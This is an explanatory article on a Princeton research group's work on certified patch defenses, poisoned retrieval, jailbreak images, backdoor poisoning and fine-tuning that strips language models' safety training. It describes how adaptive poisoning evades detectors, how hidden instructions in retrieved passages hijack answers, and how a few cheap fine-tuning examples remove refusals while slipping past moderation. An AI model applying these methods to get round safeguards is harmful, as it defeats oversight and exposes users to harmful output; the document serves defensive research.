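# Prateek Mittal's Princeton group: certified defenses, poisoned data and the fragility of language-model safety training

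## The group and how it defines an attack

Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, leads a research group on the security of machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The group studies how such software behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Much of its work concerns image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list, and language models, which write text. Its best-known results include PatchGuard, a 2020 defense for classifiers that comes with a mathematical proof. The group also found that a little extra training can undo a language model's safety training (2023) and that this safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply (2024).

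Mittal came to the subject from network security and privacy, which are still the main research interests listed on Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal* page. After a doctorate at the University of Illinois under Nikita Borisov and a postdoc at Berkeley with Dawn Song, Mittal's work included the certificates that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. According to the *Prateek Mittal* profile from the Blavatnik Awards, a US science prize, that work secured more than 350 million websites. Grants listed by Princeton University show a shift toward machine learning, from de-anonymization in 2016 and internet censorship in 2017 to adversarial learning in 2018 and, from 2022, the security of federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. Network security researchers assume that an attacker has read the published protocol, and the group makes the same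 assumption in its machine-learning papers.

Two doctoral students led most of the work described here. Chong Xiang led the defenses against image patches. Xiang finished at Princeton in 2024 and joined NVIDIA's security and privacy research team in 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Chong Xiang* page. Xiangyu Qi led the work on poisoned data and language models and is now a member of technical staff at OpenAI, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Peter Henderson, an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, advised Qi jointly with Mittal and co-led the later language-model papers. OpenAI also helped fund the 2024 work, according to *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025).

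"The Princeton group" is shorthand, since some of the authors worked elsewhere. PatchGuard's second author, Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, was at the University of Chicago. Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) has three lead authors, one of them at Virginia Tech, and further authors at IBM Research and Stanford, where Henderson then worked.

### The threat model

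A security study starts with a threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change, and what counts as a successful attack. Claiming that a classifier is secure means little without a threat model, because no classifier is secure against an attacker who can replace it.

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set freely to make a classifier err. Xiang and Mittal (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give an example in which a printed patch on a stop sign changes a classifier's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit 80." Earlier work from the group, *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), also attacked the sign recognition of autonomous cars. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) set out the full threat model for patches in *PatchGuard*.

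The group first specifies what the attacker knows, which is the defense algorithm, the classifier's architecture and its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior). It deliberately assumes this much knowledge because a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less.

Then the permitted changes. A sticker covers one part of the scene, so the attacker may give the pixels in one contiguous region any values at all and may touch nothing outside it. The region can sit anywhere, even on top of the sign. In symbols, let x be the original image, x″ the content of the sticker, and p a mask equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The attacked image is then

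x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The defender has an upper bound on the size of the region but does not know its position. Much of the earlier research on attacked images used a different rule, under which an attacker could alter every pixel by a tiny amount. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, object that somebody with paint or stickers cannot do that.

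Finally, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. Forcing a particular one, such as "speed limit 80," is harder, and a defense that prevents every wrong label also prevents that one. Raising an alarm does not count as a successful defense under this definition, because the classifier must still answer "stop sign."

The threat model depends on where the attacker can intervene. The sticker alters the input to a classifier that is already in use. An attacker with access to the training data can act much earlier through data poisoning, which means changing part of that data to change how the model behaves. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a poisoned sign classifier might classify every stop sign correctly in testing and fail only on signs that carry a certain mark.

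The remaining entry point is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which companies sell as a way to adapt a model to a customer's needs. In Qi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can fine-tune a language model either on weights that anyone can download or by uploading examples to the vendor's service. An attacker who uses the vendor's service never sees the weights and has little control over the training procedure, so the attack works through the data. It succeeds when the model stops following its safety rules. The paper also considers a customer with harmless data and no bad intent whose fine-tuning weakens the model's safety by accident. That case has no attacker, so it falls outside a threat model in the strict sense.

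### Tested defenses and proved ones

Every defense makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers track this effect with clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. How well a defense works under attack is harder to establish. The obvious method is an empirical test, in which researchers run the known attacks and count how often the classifier still answers correctly.

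Chiang and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. One defense they examined, Local Gradient Smoothing, dampens regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside an adversarial patch. Attackers usually find a patch by repeatedly computing which pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error and making those changes. When that search ignored the smoothing step, the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy against a patch covering about 2% of the image. When Chiang and colleagues included the step, so that the search looked for patches that still worked after smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%. The same approach reduced accuracy under a second defense, Digital Watermarking, from 56% to 13%. These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, which makes them weaker than the attacker in the stop-sign example.

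The collapse occurs because a search that finds no working patch does not prove that none exists, and somebody who knows the defense can build a better search. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack.

A proof bounds the same quantity from below. For an image x with correct label y, the defender tries to show that the defended classifier D satisfies

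D(x′) = y for every x′ the threat model allows.

*PatchCURE* (2023), a later paper in Xiang's line of patch defenses, describes a certification procedure that takes each labeled test image and returns "true" only if the guarantee holds against all possible attackers, including those who know everything about the defense. The share of images that pass is the certified robust accuracy, which the PatchGuard paper calls provable robust accuracy. Xiang and Mittal report 89.0% for PatchGuard on a set of photographs in ten categories, against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels. For the images that pass, the procedure proves, without running any attack, that no patch of that size can change the answer, whatever its position or content. On the 1,000-category ImageNet, the figure is 32.2%. An attacker can't necessarily break the other 67.8%, because the classifier may mislabel some of them without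 any attack and the proof may be too coarse to certify others.

The guarantee covers only attacks within the threat model. It does not cover a sticker larger than the assumed bound, a tinted film over the whole sign, or a backdoor whose trigger is spread across the image. It also does not cover two stickers on opposite edges of the sign, which Xiang and colleagues need an extension of their method to handle. The shape of the patch matters less, because a certificate for a square also covers any patch that fits inside the square.

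Another limit is that the certification procedure needs the correct label, which a car on the road does not have. Certified robust accuracy is measured on a labeled test set, and how well it estimates robust accuracy on new photographs depends on how closely they resemble that set.

### Language models and safety alignment

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, one of these becomes the next piece of the reply, and the process repeats. Since the output at each step is a probability distribution, researchers can compare two models token by token. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the next token t it is

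KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)],

which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The group uses it to find out where in a reply safety training has changed a model.

Developers first train a language model to predict text from the web, which does not teach it to refuse requests. Safety alignment is the later training that makes it refuse harmful ones. Two common methods are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies guide the training. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a safety-aligned model comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

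Fine-tuning uses the same machinery with other data. Each example holds a system prompt s (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message u and a desired reply a. Starting from the aligned model's weights θ, the procedure looks for a change Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ),

summed over the examples. In words, it makes the desired replies as probable as it can. No term in the formula mentions safety. Refusals survive only to the extent that the new examples leave them alone.

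### Measuring harm

Somebody has to judge how a language model responded to a harmful request, because the reply can refuse, hedge, change the subject, half-answer or comply, whereas a classifier's label such as "stop sign" is either right or wrong. Qi and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose, now known as HEx-PHI. They drew 11 categories from the lists of prohibited uses that OpenAI and Meta publish for their models, including malware, fraud, physical harm, privacy violations and political campaigning, and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all.

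HEx-PHI also leaves out some uses that vendors prohibit, namely tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-stakes government decisions. The models the researchers checked mostly complied with such requests even before any attack. Leaving these uses out makes sense in a study of how models lose their refusals, but it means that a low score on HEx-PHI isn't evidence that a model follows its vendor's whole policy.

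GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grades each reply from 1 to 5. It receives the usage policy, the request, the reply and a scoring guide, and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. A reply that declines or steers toward something acceptable gets a 1. A 4 means the reply contains plainly prohibited content but doesn't fully deliver what the user wanted, and a 5 means it carries out the request without deviation. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 replies that score 5. In later work, the group calls the same share the attack success rate when the model is under attack.

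The cheaper methods of the time did worse than GPT-4 at identifying harmful replies. Moderation filters look for toxic or explicit language, which working malware may not contain. GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score to 91.8% of replies from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, while OpenAI's own moderation filter flagged 10.3%. Searching for stock refusal phrases came much closer to GPT-4's results overall but misjudged individual replies in both directions. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote that there is no link, but the phrase search counted the article as harmful because it contained no apology. Another reply gave instructions for attacking a website and added that such attacks are illegal, and the phrase search counted the disclaimer as a refusal.

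To check GPT-4's grading against human judgment, four of the authors graded 400 request-and-reply pairs. Agreement on the full scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When the scores were reduced to harmful or not harmful, with the cutoff at 3, kappa rose to 0.792. That is good agreement, but the cutoff that matters is 5, the one used for the harmfulness rate. The graders had also designed the scale, and all the replies came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

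A model whose replies all scored 4 would have a harmfulness rate of zero. A single rate for 330 requests can also hide differences between categories, such as a model refusing requests for hate speech but complying with requests for help with fraud, so the paper also reports categories separately. Each request gets one reply, generated with the randomness turned off, so a model that refuses once but would comply on the third try looks safe. GPT-4 judges whether a reply appears to fulfill the request, but nobody runs any code in the reply to check that it works.

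More recent work gives further reason to be careful with automated judges. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models grade the same 900 replies under the same scoring guide. The share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models caused most of the spread by labeling harmful answers "evasive" when they were framed as fiction or history, but the other five still differed by a factor of two. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite error. It compared four specialized safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from models under attack. The judges did little better than chance and often marked harmless replies as harmful. The sample was hard to judge because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals.

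Neither study tested GPT-4, so neither overturns the agreement figures from 2023, but they make it unwise to compare harmfulness rates between papers that used different judges. Within one paper that uses the same judge and requests throughout, a jump from almost no harmful replies to nearly all of them is too large to attribute to grading error, but a gap of a few points could be entirely grading error. Even comparisons within a paper need some margin for error, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists changes in writing style among the causes of judges' mistakes.

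## Attacks through the input: image patches, false documents and jailbreak images

### Why a small patch is enough

A small sticker can override the rest of a photograph because of how ordinary classifiers combine evidence. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The model mislabeled 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet test images. Without an attack, it mislabels about 24%.

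ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features. Each feature depends on one region of the image, called its receptive field, and gives a score to every class. The model averages these scores over the grid and picks the class with the highest average. Its receptive fields are 483 pixels wide, wider than the images, so a patch anywhere falls inside most of them. In the experiment, the patches raised the share of local features favoring a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%.

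Averaging the scores also makes the classifier vulnerable. The patches produced extremely large scores for the wrong class at some grid positions, and an average doesn't limit how much one position can contribute. A few huge scores can therefore outweigh all the scores the patch didn't affect.

### PatchGuard

PatchGuard changes both the receptive fields and the averaging. It can use BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, in which each local feature depends on a region only 17 pixels wide. Let p be the largest patch width the defender allows for, r the width of a receptive field, and s the distance in pixels between neighboring receptive fields. Along each side of the grid, the patch can then affect at most

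w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features, where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel-wide image is 32 pixels wide. BagNet-17's receptive fields are 8 pixels apart, so w is 6, and the patch reaches at most 36 of the 676 features.

The defense then replaces averaging with a procedure called robust masking. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero and finds the w by w window of the feature grid where that class's scores have the highest sum. It deletes the scores in that window and adds up the rest. The class with the highest remaining total becomes the answer. The mask therefore removes the large scores an attacker creates for a wrong class, and small scores don't change the result.

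The proof makes this precise. Take any wrong class, and let t be its total score outside the features the patch can reach. The attacker cannot change t. Let e be the score the attacker creates inside that area, and e′ the score in the window that the defense deletes. Because the defense always deletes the strongest window, e′ is at least as large as e, and the final score is

t + e − e′ ≤ t.

The bound holds however large e is, but it assumes a detection threshold T of zero, at which the defense always deletes a window. With a higher threshold, the defense deletes a window only if that window holds more than a share T of the class's total score, and the bound loosens to t/(1 − T).

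In the worst case, the attacker reduces the true class's scores under the patch to zero, and the defense then deletes the strongest remaining window. The score that is left is the true class's lower limit. If it exceeds the upper limit of every wrong class for every position of the patch, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

In an example with a row of six features and a window of two, the true class has scores 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 4 and the only wrong class has 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

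| Features under the patch | True class outside the patch | Strongest remaining window | True class keeps at least | Wrong class gets at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The true class never falls below 7 and the wrong class never rises above 3, so the procedure certifies the image. Under plain averaging, a single malicious score of 100 would have been enough for the wrong class to win.

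Masking also removes evidence from unattacked images, but this reduces clean accuracy only slightly. On the ten-category ImageNette set with a 2% patch, always masking lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0% and raised certified robust accuracy from zero to 86.7%. The small receptive fields reduce clean accuracy far more. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% clean accuracy and an undefended BagNet only 56.5%. PatchGuard's masking lowers that to 54.6%, with 26.0% certified robust accuracy against a 2% patch.

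### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoided the accuracy loss from small receptive fields by masking parts of the image itself, so it works with any classifier. Because the patch could be anywhere, masking every possible position in turn would require tens of thousands of predictions per image.

PatchCleanser instead uses a small set of overlapping masks that are large enough for at least one to completely cover any patch of the assumed size. With the default 6-by-6 grid of masks, each mask must be 64 pixels wide to handle a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image.

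In the first round, the defense applies each of the 36 masks separately and gets a prediction from the classifier for each. If all the predictions agree, it returns the shared label. If they don't, it checks each prediction that differs from the majority, one at a time. It keeps the mask that produced that prediction and adds each mask in the set as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions match the differing prediction, the defense returns that label. Otherwise it moves on to the next differing prediction. If none passes the check, it returns the majority label.

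An image qualifies for a certificate if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. This is enough because a mask that covers the patch removes all of the attacker's pixels, so the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the clean image under that mask. Suppose the defense nevertheless returned a wrong label:

- It cannot have come from unanimous agreement in the first round, because the mask covering the patch gives the correct label.
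- It cannot have come from a dissenter in the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and breaks the agreement.
- It cannot have come from the majority by default. The correct label would then have been a dissenter, and all its two-mask predictions would have been correct, so the defense would already have returned it.

With a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Without a defense, the same classifier has 84.8% clean accuracy. Part of the improvement over PatchGuard comes from the stronger classifier, but PatchCleanser with a ResNet reached 53.0% certified robust accuracy, about twice PatchGuard's figure.

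Certified accuracy remains below clean accuracy because the certification test is strict. Thirty-six masks form 666 different pairs, and an image is certified only if the classifier predicts correctly under every pair. Two masks can hide most of a small object, so the classifier may fail even without an attack.

### Patch size, number of masks and computing cost

The guarantee covers only patches up to the assumed size, so a cautious defender will assume a large patch. Fewer images can then be certified, but accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes. When Xiang and colleagues set up PatchCleanser for a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image, clean accuracy stayed above 80% while certified accuracy fell to 20.5%.

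A long, thin patch can extend beyond a square mask of the same area, so covering every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image takes masks of six shapes. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for square patches to 49.8% for all such rectangles. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% for one 2% patch.

Using fewer masks makes the defense faster, but each mask must be larger to leave no gaps. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds per image instead of 672. Certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

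*PatchCURE* combines the two designs to reduce this computation. The first part of the network has small receptive fields and runs once. Double masking then operates on the resulting features instead of pixels, so only the last part of the network runs repeatedly. Splitting the network later makes the defense faster and, in general, less robust. The following results are for ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's results are slightly lower than in its original paper because *PatchCURE* used no extra training data.

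| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, fastest transformer version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

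PatchCURE certifies 18 percentage points more images than PatchGuard while running nearly as fast as an undefended model. But certifying more than 60% of images still limits it to about two images per second on the graphics card used in the tests, which is too slow to check every frame of a car's video.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended certificates to classifiers that list every object in an image, such as a street scene. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing defense to each. Jacob and colleagues chose PatchCleanser, which they still described as the state of the art for single-label images.

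They also used the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch at the bottom left of a picture could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three objects is safe from every patch, but no single patch can hide all three, so at least one correct label is guaranteed.

On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, this reasoning raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%. Average precision reflects both the share of reported objects that are in the image and the share of objects in the image that are reported. On clean images, the score was 85.3% with the defense and 91.1% without it. Reducing the masks from 36 to 16 lowered scores by at most two points, so the extra computation for more masks helps less here than in the single-label tests.

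### False documents

The masking defenses work because the attacker can't change most of the image. In some language-model systems, an attacker likewise controls only part of the input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a question, such as text from web pages, and adds them to the model's prompt. One malicious passage can supply a false fact or contain instructions that the model follows instead of the user's.

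*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defense that divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. In the main tests, each of ten passages formed its own group, and the attacker could insert one passage with any content at any rank. The inserted passage replaced the lowest-ranked original, leaving nine that the attacker could not alter.

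For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. If the leading answer is more than one vote ahead among the nine untouched passages, one malicious passage cannot change the result. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words.

One solution is to count keywords. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages. Suppose the threshold is three and the attacker controls one passage. A keyword that appears in three or more of the untouched answers always survives, and one that appears in fewer than two never does, so the attacker can only determine whether keywords that appear exactly twice survive. The certification procedure generates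 an answer for every combination of those keywords and records the worst one. If there are too many combinations to check, it counts the question as not certified.

RobustRAG's other solution works one token at a time and suits longer replies. It adds up the next-token probabilities the model computes from each passage. Since no probability exceeds 1, one malicious passage can reduce the top token's lead by at most 1. When the lead is too small, the defense uses the token the model would produce without any passages.

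With Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly and had 71% certified. On short-answer news questions, the keyword method got 71% right without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system, but only 38% were certified. The tests used 100 questions per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. For longer biographies, the guarantee applies to a score from another language model, and the researchers estimated some of these guarantees from a sample of possible replies.

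Xiang and colleagues also ran real attacks. On the short-answer news questions, a passage with hidden instructions made an undefended Llama 2 model give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 1%. The keyword method cut the attacker's success rate to 12% and raised accuracy to 64%. Across all the tests, attacks against RobustRAG succeeded at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

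RobustRAG's guarantee requires more useful passages than malicious ones, so it no longer holds when five of the ten retrieved passages are malicious. The search engine therefore has to keep most malicious pages out before RobustRAG can help. Because RobustRAG answers from each passage separately, it is also poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from several documents.

### Jailbreak images

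Some language models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker may control the whole picture. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) searched for an image that would make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. The search resembles fine-tuning on a few examples, except that it changes the image instead of the model's weights.

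The researchers then tested the image on MiniGPT-4, which adds image input to the open language model Vicuna. They paired the image with 40 harmful requests that they had not optimized it for, generated ten replies to each, and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The table compares an ordinary image with the strongest form of the attack, in which the pixels could take any values.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Attack image |
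|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% |
| Hostility toward humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, so the increases in those rows show that the image weakened the model's refusals in general. The identity attacks were closer to the sentences' subject, but the replies also targeted groups that the sentences never mentioned. MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence when the image was harmless.

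An image attack also worked on LLaVA, a better-protected model built on Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with safety training based on human feedback. Qi and colleagues tested it with 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations and used an automated filter to judge toxicity. An image optimized for LLaVA raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%. The model's safety training had covered text and evidently did not carry over to an attack through images.

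Images made for one model worked less well on another. The best image made for MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of toxic outputs only to 17.9%, and the best one made for a third model, InstructBLIP, raised it to 20.6%. These figures favor the attacker, because the researchers reported the strongest of several images for each pair of models. The attack is therefore mainly a danger to models whose weights are public. All three were open models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on a current model.

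The attack worked better through images than through text. Searching for a text string with the same goal took about 12 times as much computation and had less effect in all four categories. Pixel values can change in very small steps, so an image search can keep moving in the direction that strengthens the attack, whereas text has to change by whole tokens. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods of searching for text attacks could narrow this gap.

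They also tried cleaning the images with DiffPure, which adds random noise and then reconstructs the picture with an image-generating model. For MiniGPT-4, this reduced the toxic share under the strongest form of the attack from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary image. It worked less reliably on the attack image with the smallest pixel changes, where the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the cleaning step, so the results have the same weakness as the early tests of patch defenses.

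Qi and colleagues explain why certificates don't solve the problem. Existing methods need too much computation to run on large language models, and most require a fixed list of possible answers. Many also assume the attacker makes only tiny changes to an image, but the changes in a jailbreak image can be obvious. RobustRAG later showed that certificates are possible for free text, at least when most of the input is trustworthy. With a jailbreak image, the attacker can choose every pixel and often writes the request as well, so the defense has no trustworthy part of the input to rely on.

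Filters that check the model's replies can still catch some harmful output, but an attacker who downloads the model can run it without those filters or image cleaning.

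## Attacks through training: poisoned data and fine-tuning

### Screening a training set for backdoors

Developers often build large training sets with automated tools and outside contractors, so nobody checks every item. An attacker who controls a small part of the data can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a trigger to some images and labeling them all as the target class. Since a backdoored classifier still does well on clean test images, a defender has to look for the poisoned images before training the final model.

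The leading detectors assumed that a backdoored model represents poisoned and clean images differently, a property called latent separability. A classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers, the latent representation, just before it picks a label. In a backdoored model, the representations of images labeled with the target class tend to form two clusters, one of genuine members and one of poisoned images that have little in common except the trigger. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, looks for a class that splits in two, and deletes the suspicious cluster. SPECTRE, the strongest of these detectors, removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned images in six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images.

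In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can remove most of this separation. They reasoned that the clusters form because the model needs only the trigger to classify a poisoned image. In their attack, some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The model has to combine it with the rest of the image, which moves the poisoned images closer to the clean ones. The trigger also varies from image to image, which keeps the poisoned images from clustering.

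They tested two versions, one with a faint pattern blended over the image and one with small patches. None of the four detectors removed more than 13.3% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE, one of the four, removed 6.9% of the blended images and none of the patched ones. When they retrained a classifier on the data SPECTRE had cleaned, the blended trigger still worked 69.0% of the time and the patch trigger 94.8%.

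Evading the detectors made the attack less effective. Without any defense, the adaptive blended trigger worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Adding many more poisoned images made the trigger conspicuous again, and the detectors began to find those images. The researchers could also still partly separate poisoned images from clean ones when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to compute the best dividing line.

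### Confusion training

Once the defender has the data, the attacker can't control how the defender uses it, so the defender can train a model that is useless as a classifier but good at exposing poisoned images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this with confusion training in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. The method requires a small reserved set of images that the defender trusts to be free of triggers, such as photographs the defender took.

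1. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data in the usual way. It learns the ordinary classes and any backdoor.
2. Training continues on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the reserved clean set, with deliberately wrong labels that change every time.
3. The defender runs the resulting model on every suspect image and flags those where the prediction matches the label.

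The second step minimizes

L = [ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) ℓ(clean images, wrong labels)] / λ,

where ℓ measures prediction error and λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels have more weight than the given ones.

Suppose the attacker has added a trigger to a photograph of a dog and labeled it "airplane." In the reserved batch, dogs are labeled "truck" one time and "frog" the next, so the model stops associating a dog's features with the label "dog." No image in that batch contains the trigger, so the model still associates the trigger with "airplane." After training, the model misclassifies an ordinary photograph of a dog but still classifies the poisoned one as "airplane." The method therefore treats a photograph as poisoned if the model's prediction matches its label, and as clean if it doesn't.

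The wrong labels on the reserved images have to keep changing because a neural network could memorize fixed ones while also fitting the suspect data, and the third step would then flag everything. Excluding the correct label also makes accidental matches on clean images rarer than random guessing would. In practice, the defender repeats the training several times and drops the images the model fits worst after each round, so poisoned images make up a growing share of the rest. The reserved images don't need human labels because the classifier from the first step labels them well enough.

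Qi and colleagues tested the method on 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. It found at least 94.2% of the poisoned images in every case and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining on the cleaned data, the triggers worked less than 5% of the time. The table gives the results for the two adaptive attacks.

| Data and trigger | Poison found by SPECTRE | Poison found by confusion training | Clean images wrongly flagged by confusion training |
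|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended | 90.2% | 96.2% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, patched | 77.8% | 96.0% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, blended | 0% | 98.3% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs, patched | 0% | 94.2% | 2.6% |

SPECTRE found 90.2% of the blended poison on CIFAR-10 here but only 6.9% in the earlier paper, which used a much smaller network. So whether the clusters appear depends on the network and the data as well as the attack, and a defender can't know in advance whether they will.

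Confusion training also scaled to ImageNet, where it found at least 99.5% of the poison in three standard attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Detection fell to 86.6% and 83.6% against two attacks that strained its assumptions. The method was unreliable with two of the four network designs the researchers tried, apparently because those are harder to train. With a reserved set of 250 images instead of the usual 2,000, it wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of the clean data, although a classifier trained on what remained still had more than 91% accuracy on clean inputs. Unlike PatchGuard, confusion training comes with no proof, and the researchers expect that stronger adaptive attacks may be possible.

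### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Confusion training is a way to find images that follow a different rule from the rest of the data. It is of little use when one customer supplies the whole dataset, as when a company fine-tunes a language model through a vendor's service. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on ordinary data can remove some of them.

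The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on three kinds of data. The first contained harmful requests with compliant answers. The second contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt an unconditionally obedient persona. The third was Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. They measured the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt both times.

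| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 persona examples, highest result | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had not memorized answers to the test requests.

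The persona result depended on how long training lasted, and the shortest run on GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3% compliance. The test prompts also invoked the persona, but that alone doesn't explain the increase, because the original model complied with none of them.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly left most refusals in place, but requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others. A developer who then tested only for hate speech could easily miss the damage.

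### Screening, safety data and audits

A vendor could try to screen the uploaded data. Qi and colleagues ran existing moderation tools on their 100 harmful examples, and OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The check built into the fine-tuning service at the time stopped none of them. GPT-4, given the usage policy and asked to grade the examples, flagged all 100, which shows that much better screening was already possible. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the persona examples, and Alpaca contains nothing that a filter should reject.

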